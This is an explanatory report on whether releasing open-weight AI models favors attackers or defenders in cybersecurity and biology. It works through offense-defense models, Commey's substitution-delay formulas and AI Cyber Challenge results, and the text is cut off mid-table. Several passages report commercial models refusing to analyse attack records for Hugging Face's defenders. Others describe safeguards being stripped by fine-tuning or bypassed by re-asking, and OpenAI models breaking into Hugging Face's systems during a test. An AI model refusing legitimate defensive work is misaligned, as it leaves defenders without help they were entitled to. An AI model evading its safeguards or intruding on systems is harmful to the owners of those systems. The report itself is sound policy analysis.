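# How the offense-defense balance in cybersecurity and biology affects open-weight AI release

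## What does it mean for an open release to favor attackers or defenders?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training a model can cost millions of dollars, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without paying that cost again. Once people have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them. The developers of many commercial models instead keep the weights on computers they control and sell access through an interface, so they can monitor users and cut them off.

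A company that publishes a model's weights gives the same tool to people who break into computer systems and people who protect them. It also gives that tool to anyone who might want to cause a disease outbreak and to the much larger number who work to prevent one. Long before modern AI, computer security researchers and military theorists were debating whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same tool. The answer may differ between software and biology.

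### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines open models by the wide availability of their weights. A developer can meet this definition while keeping its training data and code private. It can also forbid certain uses in a license, though a license does little to stop a criminal. The developer can ask hosting sites to remove the files, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) cites LLaMA, a language model that Meta meant to share only with researchers it had approved. Someone leaked the weights a week later. Releasing a safer version doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has to install it and a user who wants harmful output has a good reason to keep the old one.

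Built-in refusals are weak for a related reason. Some safeguards are filters, separate code that checks requests or outputs, and a person running a private copy can simply leave them out. Seger and colleagues report that disabling the filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion took deleting one line of code. Other refusals are trained into the weights, but a user can often remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Adding a dangerous ability that the model lacked is harder, since it takes a suitable dataset and more expertise. Running a model also costs far less than training one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while renting the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour.

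Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in the scale of what they can do, from using a model. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A model may give a novice a lot of uplift over having no help and still add almost no marginal risk, if a search engine or a rival's model would have helped just as much. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about open language models that produce accurate information on dangerous pathogens, since the same information is already on the internet. They also point out that users have fine-tuned some closed models past their safeguards, so a fair test compares open release with the protection that closed access actually gives.

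### The argument from software disclosure

Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while wartime posters warned that loose lips sink ships, and the two slogans cannot both be right in general. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) addresses this conflict by sorting disclosures according to how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. On the open-source view, publishing software code helps defenders a lot and attackers little. Publishing the location of a minefield helps attackers a lot and defenders little. Other disclosures help both sides or neither.

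Swire argued that a hidden defense works best against a first attack. Hackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program over and over and learn from each attempt, so its flaws will not stay secret for long, and hiding the code mostly keeps away outsiders who would have helped to fix it. This argument for disclosure assumes that disclosure gives attackers little, that it improves the design of defenses, and that the improved defenses spread to other users. Swire warned that at least one of these assumptions often fails. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* provides evidence against the first by comparing attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The comparison does not show whether later improvements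 to the code outweighed this harm.

A capable open-weight model helps both attackers and defenders, so which side its release favors depends on how much it helps each. It does not fit well in the category where open-source advocates place published code.

The software argument entered AI in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI released the model in stages and called this "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that malicious actors would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show how easy it was. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought the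 critics' reasoning was often sound for software flaws but doubted that it carried over to AI. They broke the reasoning into factors, which helps show where it fails.

### A software flaw and a pathogen

One factor Shevlane and Dafoe consider is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. With a software flaw they often would, because flaws are in constant supply and are normally easier to find than scientific discoveries, so publishing one does less harm than it seems to. Shevlane and Dafoe do not apply this factor to pathogens, but it extends to them fairly easily. Textbook facts are available to anyone, but expertise belongs to a small group of trained people, few of whom would misuse it. A source that spread that expertise widely could give attackers a good deal they would otherwise lack.

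A second factor is whether each side can understand and use the published knowledge. Ready-made attack code lets a person with very little skill exploit a software flaw, and the programmers who maintain the software can use the same publication to repair it. Making a pathogen takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill that a document cannot supply, which limits what attackers gain from publication. Defenders may gain little as well, if knowing how someone makes a pathogen doesn't help to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example from nuclear weapons, where the design of an enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

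Among attackers, the gains therefore go mostly to people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a model's weights widens this zone to include people who cannot afford to train one.

Defenders also need a solution to be possible and people to work on it. When a software flaw is disclosed, many programmers can work on it, and they can often write a patch within weeks that removes it completely. Far fewer teams can develop a vaccine, and for some viruses nobody has yet produced one. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that in such cases publication loses one of the main ways it could protect people. They acknowledge that this conclusion can change when an effective treatment is possible within a reasonable time.

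The last factor is how easily a fix spreads. A website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once, and much downloaded software updates itself, whereas health services have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and persuade people to take it. Seger and colleagues note that developers and users of open-source software more often than not fail to install patches, but software fixes still clearly spread more easily than vaccines. Overall, nearly every factor favors publishing details of a software flaw, while most count against publishing details of a pathogen. The main exception for pathogens is that an attacker needs laboratory skill to use the information.

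Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded from this that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and the habit of trusting a familiar voice can't be patched. But this reason does not apply to a model that finds software bugs, because those can be patched. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) makes the general point that one AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another.

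### Why the balance can move

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending in a given domain. Scholars of international relations first applied the idea to the conquest of territory. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on holding it.

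Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio changes as both sides invest more, so it is not a fixed property of a technology. Their simplest illustration is a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as valuable.

They build a small model of the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about. A system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

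S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Suppose there are ten flaws and the two sides always put in equal effort. At one unit of effort each, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. The expected number rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten, because the defender has found every flaw. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of ground invasion, in which the attacker breaks through thinly held points until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front.

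Open release raises the capability of both sides at once, so whether it helps defenders depends on where the two sides stand on the curve. The model leaves out a lot, however. It assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it, even before it is repaired. It also omits an effect that would help defenders. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the attacker is left with fewer, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might produce such an overlap. This could plausibly happen when both sides run the same open-weight AI model.

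Other kinds of conflict need not follow the curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably favors offense at every scale. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile, then on average five of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and fifty of a hundred get past a hundred. They consider drone swarms uncertain and leave attacks with pathogens to future work. The condition to check for pathogens is what they call saturation, the point at which defenders cover every route of attack. It is far from obvious that defenses against disease ever reach it.

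### Two early readings

Seger and colleagues applied Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to open models in 2023. They judged that open-sourcing had so far brought large net benefits, but that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models likely to appear soon. They thought the balance leaned further toward offense for open models than for open-source software, partly because attackers can remove a model's safeguards and because its flaws are hard to diagnose and fix. They called the conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary by model and application.

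In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence on misuse of open models with a six-step test. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defenses, presents evidence of the marginal risk that open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties. Six of seven earlier misuse studies left this analysis incomplete. Applying the test to two cases, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

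The two works disagree less than their tone suggests, since one is a forecast about future models and the other assesses the evidence available at the time. Both date from the era of Llama 2 and GPT-4. The low estimate of cyber risk also rested on the explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not change the balance dramatically. Both assumptions are open questions today.

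### Which balance?

Lohn (2025), in a review of how AI may help hackers and defenders, objects to the idea of a single offense-defense balance, at least in cyber conflict. The term can refer to the temptation to start a war, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce a rival, or the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords, and one of these can change without the others changing. Lohn collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and concludes that defining one balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable". Lohn considers it more useful to ask how AI changes the current situation.

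Whether an open release favors attackers or defenders in a given domain depends on how it changes net harm there. That change is the extra harm attackers do because they have the model, minus the harm defenders prevent because they have it. The release favors attackers if the result is positive and defenders if it is negative. Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers do 100 units of harm a year, and a release lets them do 10 more but lets defenders prevent 15. Harm falls to 95, so the release has favored defenders, even though attackers may still succeed in most of their attacks. This measure leaves out economic growth, science and the other benefits of openness, which a full welfare calculation has to include.

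The sum also needs a baseline, and the sources disagree about which one to use. Marginal risk compares a release with the tools people already have, so a developer whose rival has published an equally capable model can claim its own release changes almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to discount a release's effects for what another group would soon publish, because every group can make the same excuse. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. Existing tools are a suitable baseline for a decision about one model when a rival's weights are already out. For a government writing a rule that binds every developer, the right comparison is a world in which none of them publishes, and the same model can matter a great deal against that baseline.

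## How is the break-even point for a release calculated?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives ordinary users a useful tool and helps defenders prevent some harm. It also makes some new attacks possible and gives up the chance to withdraw the model later. Adding these effects together gives the net value of the release:

net value = general benefit + defensive gain − added attacks − cost of irreversibility.

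General benefit covers economic and scientific uses unrelated to attack or defense. Added attacks are the marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to measure. The loss from irreversibility is the expected harm from being unable to recall a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer believed.

Each term grows with the model's capability, at a rate that depends on the domain. The break-even level is the capability at which the sum falls to zero. Suppose, hypothetically, that capability c starts at zero, general benefit is 3c and harm from added attacks is c². In software, where defenders can use a model nearly as well as attackers, suppose the defensive gain is 0.8c² and irreversibility subtracts 0.1c². Net value is then 3c − 0.3c², which falls to zero at c = 10. If defenders in another domain gain only 0.1c² and the other terms, including harm from attacks,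 stay the same, net value becomes 3c − c². The smaller defensive gain alone lowers the break-even level to 3.

In this example, net value is positive for weak models. This fits a judgment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

There may also be more than one break-even level. If greater AI capability helps attackers at first and defenders later, as extra effort does in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the net value of a release could fall below zero and then rise above it again. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations with weak security, adds that this pattern is relevant only if companies invest in defense. A company that doesn't may never benefit from the later shift toward defenders.

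### Who finds a substitute first

The attacks a release adds are hard to estimate, partly because withholding a model only delays a determined attacker until a substitute with comparable capability becomes available, such as a rival's open model or stolen weights. Commey (2026) built a model of social welfare around this delay in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

In Commey's model, a developer has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defense. The developer can keep it behind controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it with default safeguards, or publish it with almost no restrictions. The choice affects three groups. If the developer withholds the system, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can seek a substitute, for example by stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary, or training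 a copy on the system's answers (distillation). Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, can also seek substitutes but often lack these routes. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, so they gain mainly from public release.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute, with yearly rates of λ_S for attackers and λ_D for defenders. A group's average wait is one divided by its rate, so Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, if attackers would take two years on average to train a comparable model and would wait one year on average for a rival to publish one, their combined rate is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 a year,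 and their average wait is eight months.

The model also uses a discount rate, ρ, which makes a harm count for less the later it happens. Commey sets it at 0.35 a year, so harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as harm today. Combining the two kinds of rate gives

F(λ) = λ / (λ + ρ).

F is the share of the discounted future in which a group has a substitute even though the developer withheld the model. At the baseline values, F is 0.73 for sophisticated attackers and 0.67 for defenders. F always rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D).

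A λ_S greater than λ_D is not enough to justify publishing, partly because the model may be much more useful to attackers. Commey calculates what a release adds to a group's expected capability after t years as q × e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Suppose attackers wait half a year on average for a substitute and defenders wait two years, but the model's usefulness is 5 to attackers and 1 to defenders. After one year, release has added about 0.68 units of expected capability for attackers and 0.61 for defenders, even though attackers find substitutes four times as fast.

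Opportunistic attackers have a substitution rate close to zero, so a public release gives them nearly all of the model's uplift, and restriction would have denied them most of it. The harm from irreversibility doesn't depend on whether attackers or defenders were ahead before the release.

### Deriving the threshold

Commey derives a decision rule from a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability and falls in proportion to defenders' capability. The rule compares open release (subscript B) with controlled access (subscript C). The baseline values below are for safeguarded open weights.

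| Symbol | Meaning | Commey's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Discount rate per year | 0.35 |
| λ_S, λ_D | Rates at which sophisticated attackers and defenders find substitutes | 0.95 and 0.70 a year |
| q_S | Capability that sophisticated attackers gain from the model | 1.10 |
| d_B, d_C | Capability that defenders gain from open release and from a substitute under controlled access | 1.50 and 1.049 |
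| α | Harm done per unit of attacker capability | none given |
| β | Harm prevented per unit of defender capability | none given |
| Δb | Extra general benefit of open release, per year | 0.26 |
| f | Share of defenders' capability lost because safeguards get in their way | 0.13 |
| m_O | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers if weights are open and unprotected | 0.62 |
| m_C | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers under controlled access | 0.025 |
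| δ | Share of opportunistic misuse that default safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| I_B, I_C | One-time cost of irreversibility | 0.38 and 0 |

The two values for defenders differ because Commey adds a bonus for the number of defenders. Open release reaches far more independent maintainers, who together cover software that a few selected teams would miss.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers have a substitute for a share F(λ_S) of the discounted future, so they do αq_S × F(λ_S) of harm a year on average. Under open release they have the model from the first day and do αq_S. Defenders go from preventing βd_C × F(λ_D) to preventing β(1−f)d_B. Harm from opportunistic attackers goes from m_C to (1−δ)m_O. Multiplying the one-time cost by ρ spreads it over the years, so that it can go in the same sum. Everything in this sum except F(λ_S) is independent of how fast attackers find substitutes,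 and collecting those terms gives

Z = Δb − αq_S + β[(1−f)d_B − F(λ_D)d_C] − (1−δ)m_O + m_C − ρ(I_B − I_C).

Z is the yearly advantage of open release if sophisticated attackers would never find a substitute. It is usually negative. If they would find one eventually, release does less additional harm, and its advantage rises to Z + αq_S × F(λ_S). Setting this to zero gives the break-even value of F(λ_S), which Commey calls θ:

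θ = −Z / (αq_S).

So θ is the share of the discounted future in which attackers would have to hold the capability anyway for release to break even. Solving λ/(λ+ρ) = θ for λ turns that share into a speed:

λ_S* = ρθ / (1−θ).

Open release is better than controlled access if attackers find substitutes faster than λ_S*, and worse if they find them more slowly. This threshold exists only if θ lies between zero and one. If θ is negative, release is better even when attackers would never find a substitute. If θ is one or more, controlled access is better even when attackers already have a substitute.

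All these quantities are costs and benefits to society. In Commey's account, a company would instead weigh its profit against the part of the harm it has to bear. The company could then be too restrictive, because controlled access brings in subscriptions whether or not it improves security. It could also be too open, if publishing the model wins customers while other people suffer from the misuse.

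### Three worked cases

The three cases below use Commey's baseline values for everything except α, β and, in case (c), the cost of irreversibility. The values for these exceptions are hypothetical and only illustrate how the formula behaves. Amounts are per year, in the model's arbitrary units of welfare.

| | (a) Strong defense | (b) Weak defense | (c) Weak defense, costlier irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
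| α, β, I_B | 1, 1, 0.38 | 1, 0.2, 0.38 | 1, 0.2, 0.8 |
| General benefit | +0.260 | +0.260 | +0.260 |
| Defensive gain | +0.606 | +0.121 | +0.121 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.211 | −0.211 | −0.211 |
| Irreversibility | −0.133 | −0.133 | −0.280 |
| Sophisticated attacks, if no substitute | −1.100 | −1.100 | −1.100 |
| Z | −0.578 | −1.063 | −1.210 |
| θ | 0.526 | 0.966 | 1.100 |
| λ_S* | 0.39 a year | 9.96 a year | none |
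| Average wait at break-even | 2.6 years | 5.2 weeks | none |

In case (a), a unit of defender capability prevents as much harm as a unit of attacker capability causes. Release is the better choice if sophisticated attackers would otherwise find a substitute within about 2.6 years on average, which corresponds to a rate of 0.39 per year. This threshold is well below the defenders' rate of 0.70. Release can therefore be better even when defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, so comparing λ_S with λ_D is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding.

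In case (b), a unit of defender capability prevents only a fifth as much harm, as might happen where protection takes years to build. The attackers are as dangerous as before, but releasing now is better only if they would find a substitute within about five weeks. In case (c), the loss from irreversibility is also roughly twice as high, and releasing now is worse however quickly they would find a substitute. Even if sophisticated attackers already had the capability, opportunistic misuse and irreversibility would cause losses of 0.49 a year, against 0.38 in general benefit and defense.

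The ratio α/β is the conversion rate, the harm done by a unit of attacker capability divided by the harm prevented by an equal unit of defender capability. It is 1 in case (a) and 5 in the other two. With Commey's other values, including a substitution rate of 0.95 a year for attackers, release and controlled access are equally good at a conversion rate of about 1.6. Below about 0.5, release is better at any speed of substitution, and above about 7.2 it is always worse. Commey suggests the rate could exceed 1 even in software, because generating candidate attacks often takes less work than checking every patch, and an attacker needs only one weak component.

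The five-week figure in case (b) is imprecise because dividing by 1−θ magnifies small errors when θ is close to one. Raising the cost of irreversibility from 0.38 to 0.48 shortens the five weeks to about two days, and at 0.49 there is no threshold.

Case (a) is less fragile, but it depends heavily on the assumption that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse (δ = 0.62). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that the safeguards on recent open-weight models did little to impede its testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, they simply asked a few more times. Professional testers aren't casual users, so this doesn't show that δ is zero. If δ were zero, the average wait at break-even in case (a) would shrink from 2.6 years to about five months.

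Lowering the discount rate from 35% to 5% a year lengthens the same wait to about 9.6 years, because a delay of a year or two matters less when the distant future counts for more. But a lower rate should also raise the cost of irreversibility, which represents losses that may come much later, and this would move the threshold back in the other direction.

### From a speed to a capability level

λ_S* is a speed, and it doesn't say how capable a model may be before its developer should withhold it. Capability enters the comparison in two places. A more capable model is more useful to everyone, which changes q_S, d_B, m_O and the other terms and so moves λ_S*. It is also usually further ahead of the alternatives, so attackers would have to wait longer for a substitute, and the actual λ_S falls. If harm grows faster than defense, λ_S* rises while λ_S falls, and the break-even capability level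 is where they meet. If defense grows faster, λ_S* may fall as well, and they may never meet.

Commey points out that two equally capable models can therefore call for different decisions if attackers have a substitute for only one of them. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt and colleagues reached a related conclusion using a game between a developer, an attacker and a defender. In that game, welfare depended on the capability gap between defender and attacker, and raising both to a higher common level did not increase welfare.

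The best available evidence on the actual λ_S is the lag between closed models and comparable open ones. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. In July 2026 it reported that the leading open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

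*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that several flagship open models trailed in general capability by roughly two to six months when their weights were released. The gap could widen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, would trail by nine months if export controls and tighter security against distillation slow their developers.

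If AISI's lag of four to seven months is the average wait for a substitute, λ_S is between about 1.7 and 3 a year, which is far above the threshold in case (a) and far below it in case (b). On that assumption, a developer should publish in case (a) and withhold in case (b), even though the model and the attackers are the same.

Reading the lag this way has several problems. Commey warns that the time between two releases is not the time a particular attacker needs. An attacker could get a model much sooner by stealing it. A poorly funded attacker may be able to download an open model long before being able to use it. The developer of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. AISI tested only hacking, so its results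 don't show how long the lag is in biology.

A rival's open model is unlike most substitutes because everyone gets it on the same day. If defenders as well as attackers wait six months on average, λ_D is 2, and defenders gain less from a release because they would soon have had something similar. In case (a) the threshold rises to 0.82 a year, which is well below 2, so release is still better. In case (b) θ rises just above one, and controlled access is better at every speed. Commey's formula leaves out an effect that favors release. The rival's model would reach opportunistic attackers too, but the formula assumes their misuse stays low and constant under controlled access, so it overstates how much misuse one developer can prevent by holding back.

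When a comparable model is already freely available, this last effect is probably larger. Evaluations seldom settle the question because most still don't systematically compare models with what is already available, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

The lag may also be misleading for a policy that stops the leading developers altogether. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. The follower learns less as it catches up, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its current lead suggests. The catch-up time is the current lead multiplied by

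(1+u) × ln(1+u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. In Gan's example the follower is six months behind and u is about 3.9, which gives a catch-up time of twelve months. Gan was studying a pause between two rival countries and chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not estimates for open-weight models. But the example shows why the existing lag suits the decision of one developer in a moving field better than it suits a general halt.

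### How the answer depends on the inputs

Commey also ran a fuller version of the model, in which harm rises more than proportionally as attackers pull ahead of defenders. It compares all four release policies across 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, and a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model early, was best in 31.3%. Controlled access was best in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

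These shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best at 7.7% of the points with narrower ranges and at 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights are best at 33.4%. The wider ranges include more extreme conditions, some of which favor controlled access.

In the scan, controlled access comes out ahead at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and at 38.2% in the highest quarter. The speed at which attackers find substitutes has a weaker effect, with the share for controlled access falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The share falls further, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the general benefits of openness rise. In this model, opportunistic misuse and the general benefits of openness matter at least as much as whether attackers would get the capability anyway, which is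 often the focus of arguments about open release.

The scan is of little use for domains where defense is very weak. The input closest to the conversion rate is the model's usefulness to attackers divided by its usefulness to defenders. It reaches at most 1.8 in the main scan and 2.2 in the widest one, well below the five-to-one rate in cases (b) and (c). Commey also kept the discount rate fixed and treated the cost of irreversibility as a single expected sum. That sum may be a poor summary if most of the danger lies in a few enormous disasters.

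Commey says plainly that the baseline values are illustrative. Six quantities that a real decision would need remain unmeasured:

1. how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long it takes different kinds of defenders to get a substitute that they may legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access to a model into tested protection that is actually in place;
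4. how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra defense comes from wider participation, and how the cost of turning capability into attacks compares with the cost of turning it into protection;
6. how often the controls on hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

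The published lags are only indirect evidence for the first of these. For the last, Commey cites a single incident. In July 2026, commercial models refused to analyze the records of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so its staff finished the job with an open-weight model on their own machines. One incident cannot show how often this happens. The fifth item includes the conversion rate, and changing that rate alone moved the break-even wait from 2.6 years to five weeks.

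## Do open models help software defenders find and fix flaws?

In software, the conversion rate will be low if defenders can turn a model's help into protection about as easily as attackers turn it into harm. There are two good reasons to expect this. First, a company can run a model over every change its programmers propose and fix the flaws it finds before release, while an attacker has to wait until the program is out. Second, the company has the source code, tests and build tools, while someone attacking a commercial product often has only the finished version.

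Once the owner fixes a flaw, the fix works in every copy of the software that receives it, and copying the fix takes almost no effort. If a programmer spends ten hours on a fix and a million machines install it, that is less than a twentieth of a second of work per machine.

These advantages have limits. Attackers can scan open-source code as soon as its maintainers publish it. A lot of flawed code is already in use, and its owners wrote it without such models. Many users are also slow to install fixes.

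### From a flaw to a working fix

Repairing a flaw takes four steps, and AI does not help attackers and defenders equally at each of them.

Models help both attackers and defenders find flaws, the places where code can go wrong, but defenders can usually stop sooner after finding one. A maintainer needs an input that triggers the flaw, mainly to confirm that it is real and not a false alarm, and an input that crashes the program is often enough. An attacker needs an exploit, which makes the program do something useful to the attacker, such as running the attacker's commands. Writing an exploit is usually much harder than causing a crash.

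The next step is writing the fix, which only defenders need to do. A model that is good at ordinary programming can help them with it. They then have to check that the fix removes the flaw and that the program still works.

Exploits are easier to check than patches because they either work or don't, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. A maintainer whose patches failed that often would break the program for everyone who installed them. A model equally good at all four steps helps defenders with more of their work, but attackers can tolerate many more of its mistakes.

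### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI at both finding and fixing software flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition, and teams built systems that did both tasks without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final using the finalists' code and the organizers' records. Some of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team.

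Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. The organizers planted 63 flaws in scored challenges drawn from 24 real open-source projects, and wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned three to six points and a proof one or two, because the organizers wanted points to reflect how much developer time each result saved.

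Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), as DARPA reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patches.

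The systems found more flaws than they fixed, particularly among the real ones, which limits how far the same tool might favor defenders. Suppose attackers had run the same systems on the same code and found the same flaws. Even if the owners had installed every patch first, 11 of the planted flaws and 13 of the real ones would have remained open to attackers until someone fixed them by other means.

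DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, defines a task success as any one of four things: a proof, a patch, a correct judgment on a bug report, or a bundle linking such results. The $152 is therefore not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on models, which comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A single efficient system would cost less, because the teams duplicated one another's work.

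Some of the success had little to do with language models. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on automatically varied inputs until something breaks. Together, six of the seven systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, with each finding between 7 and 16, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to the language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that showed the system a recent change to the code. An owner who checks a change before shipping it is in this position, and an attacker who studies a published patch to work out what it repaired is in a similar one.

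Automatic checks missed many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws, with proofs, to two simpler patching agents and kept the patches that passed every automatic check. Experts judged that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying defect in place. One fixed an image library but made it draw the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Better competition systems still got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. All these agents used models from around 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. The model fees for the two simpler agents were only about $120 and $222, but reviewing the patches took a person-week for each.

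A good model was also not enough to win. Several systems crashed or stalled, in one case probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a reliable system using only fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three. The finalists spent hundreds of dollars per challenge on clusters of rented computers, but volunteer maintainers would need that reliability on one machine and a small budget.

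The competition provides less evidence about open-weight models. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, but those systems mostly called closed models. About 94% of the teams' model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest went to Google and xAI. One team did fine-tune a version of Llama to retrieve relevant code for its patches. The spending doesn't prove that open models would have failed, partly because companies that sell closed models had donated credits. A maintainer could now try an open model in one of the published systems, which would test much more directly what open weights add.

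### How good open models were in 2026

The 2026 evidence on open models is stronger for attack skills than for repairs. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that expert researchers use open-weight models to find bugs even though closed ones are more capable. He names Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl but doesn't say how many flaws they found, so his account shows that open models can help experts but not how much. An evaluation he cites found Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model, competitive on structured security tasks but weaker than the best closed models at discovering and exploiting flaws.

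AISI's July 2026 study, which put the lag at four to seven months, measured attack skills more systematically. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for a technically minded novice to work for a specialist with ten years' experience. It also used simulated networks. One, a company with about 20 machines, required a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest open model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far into this attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier.

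The open models were also much cheaper to run, as AISI's comparisons show.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
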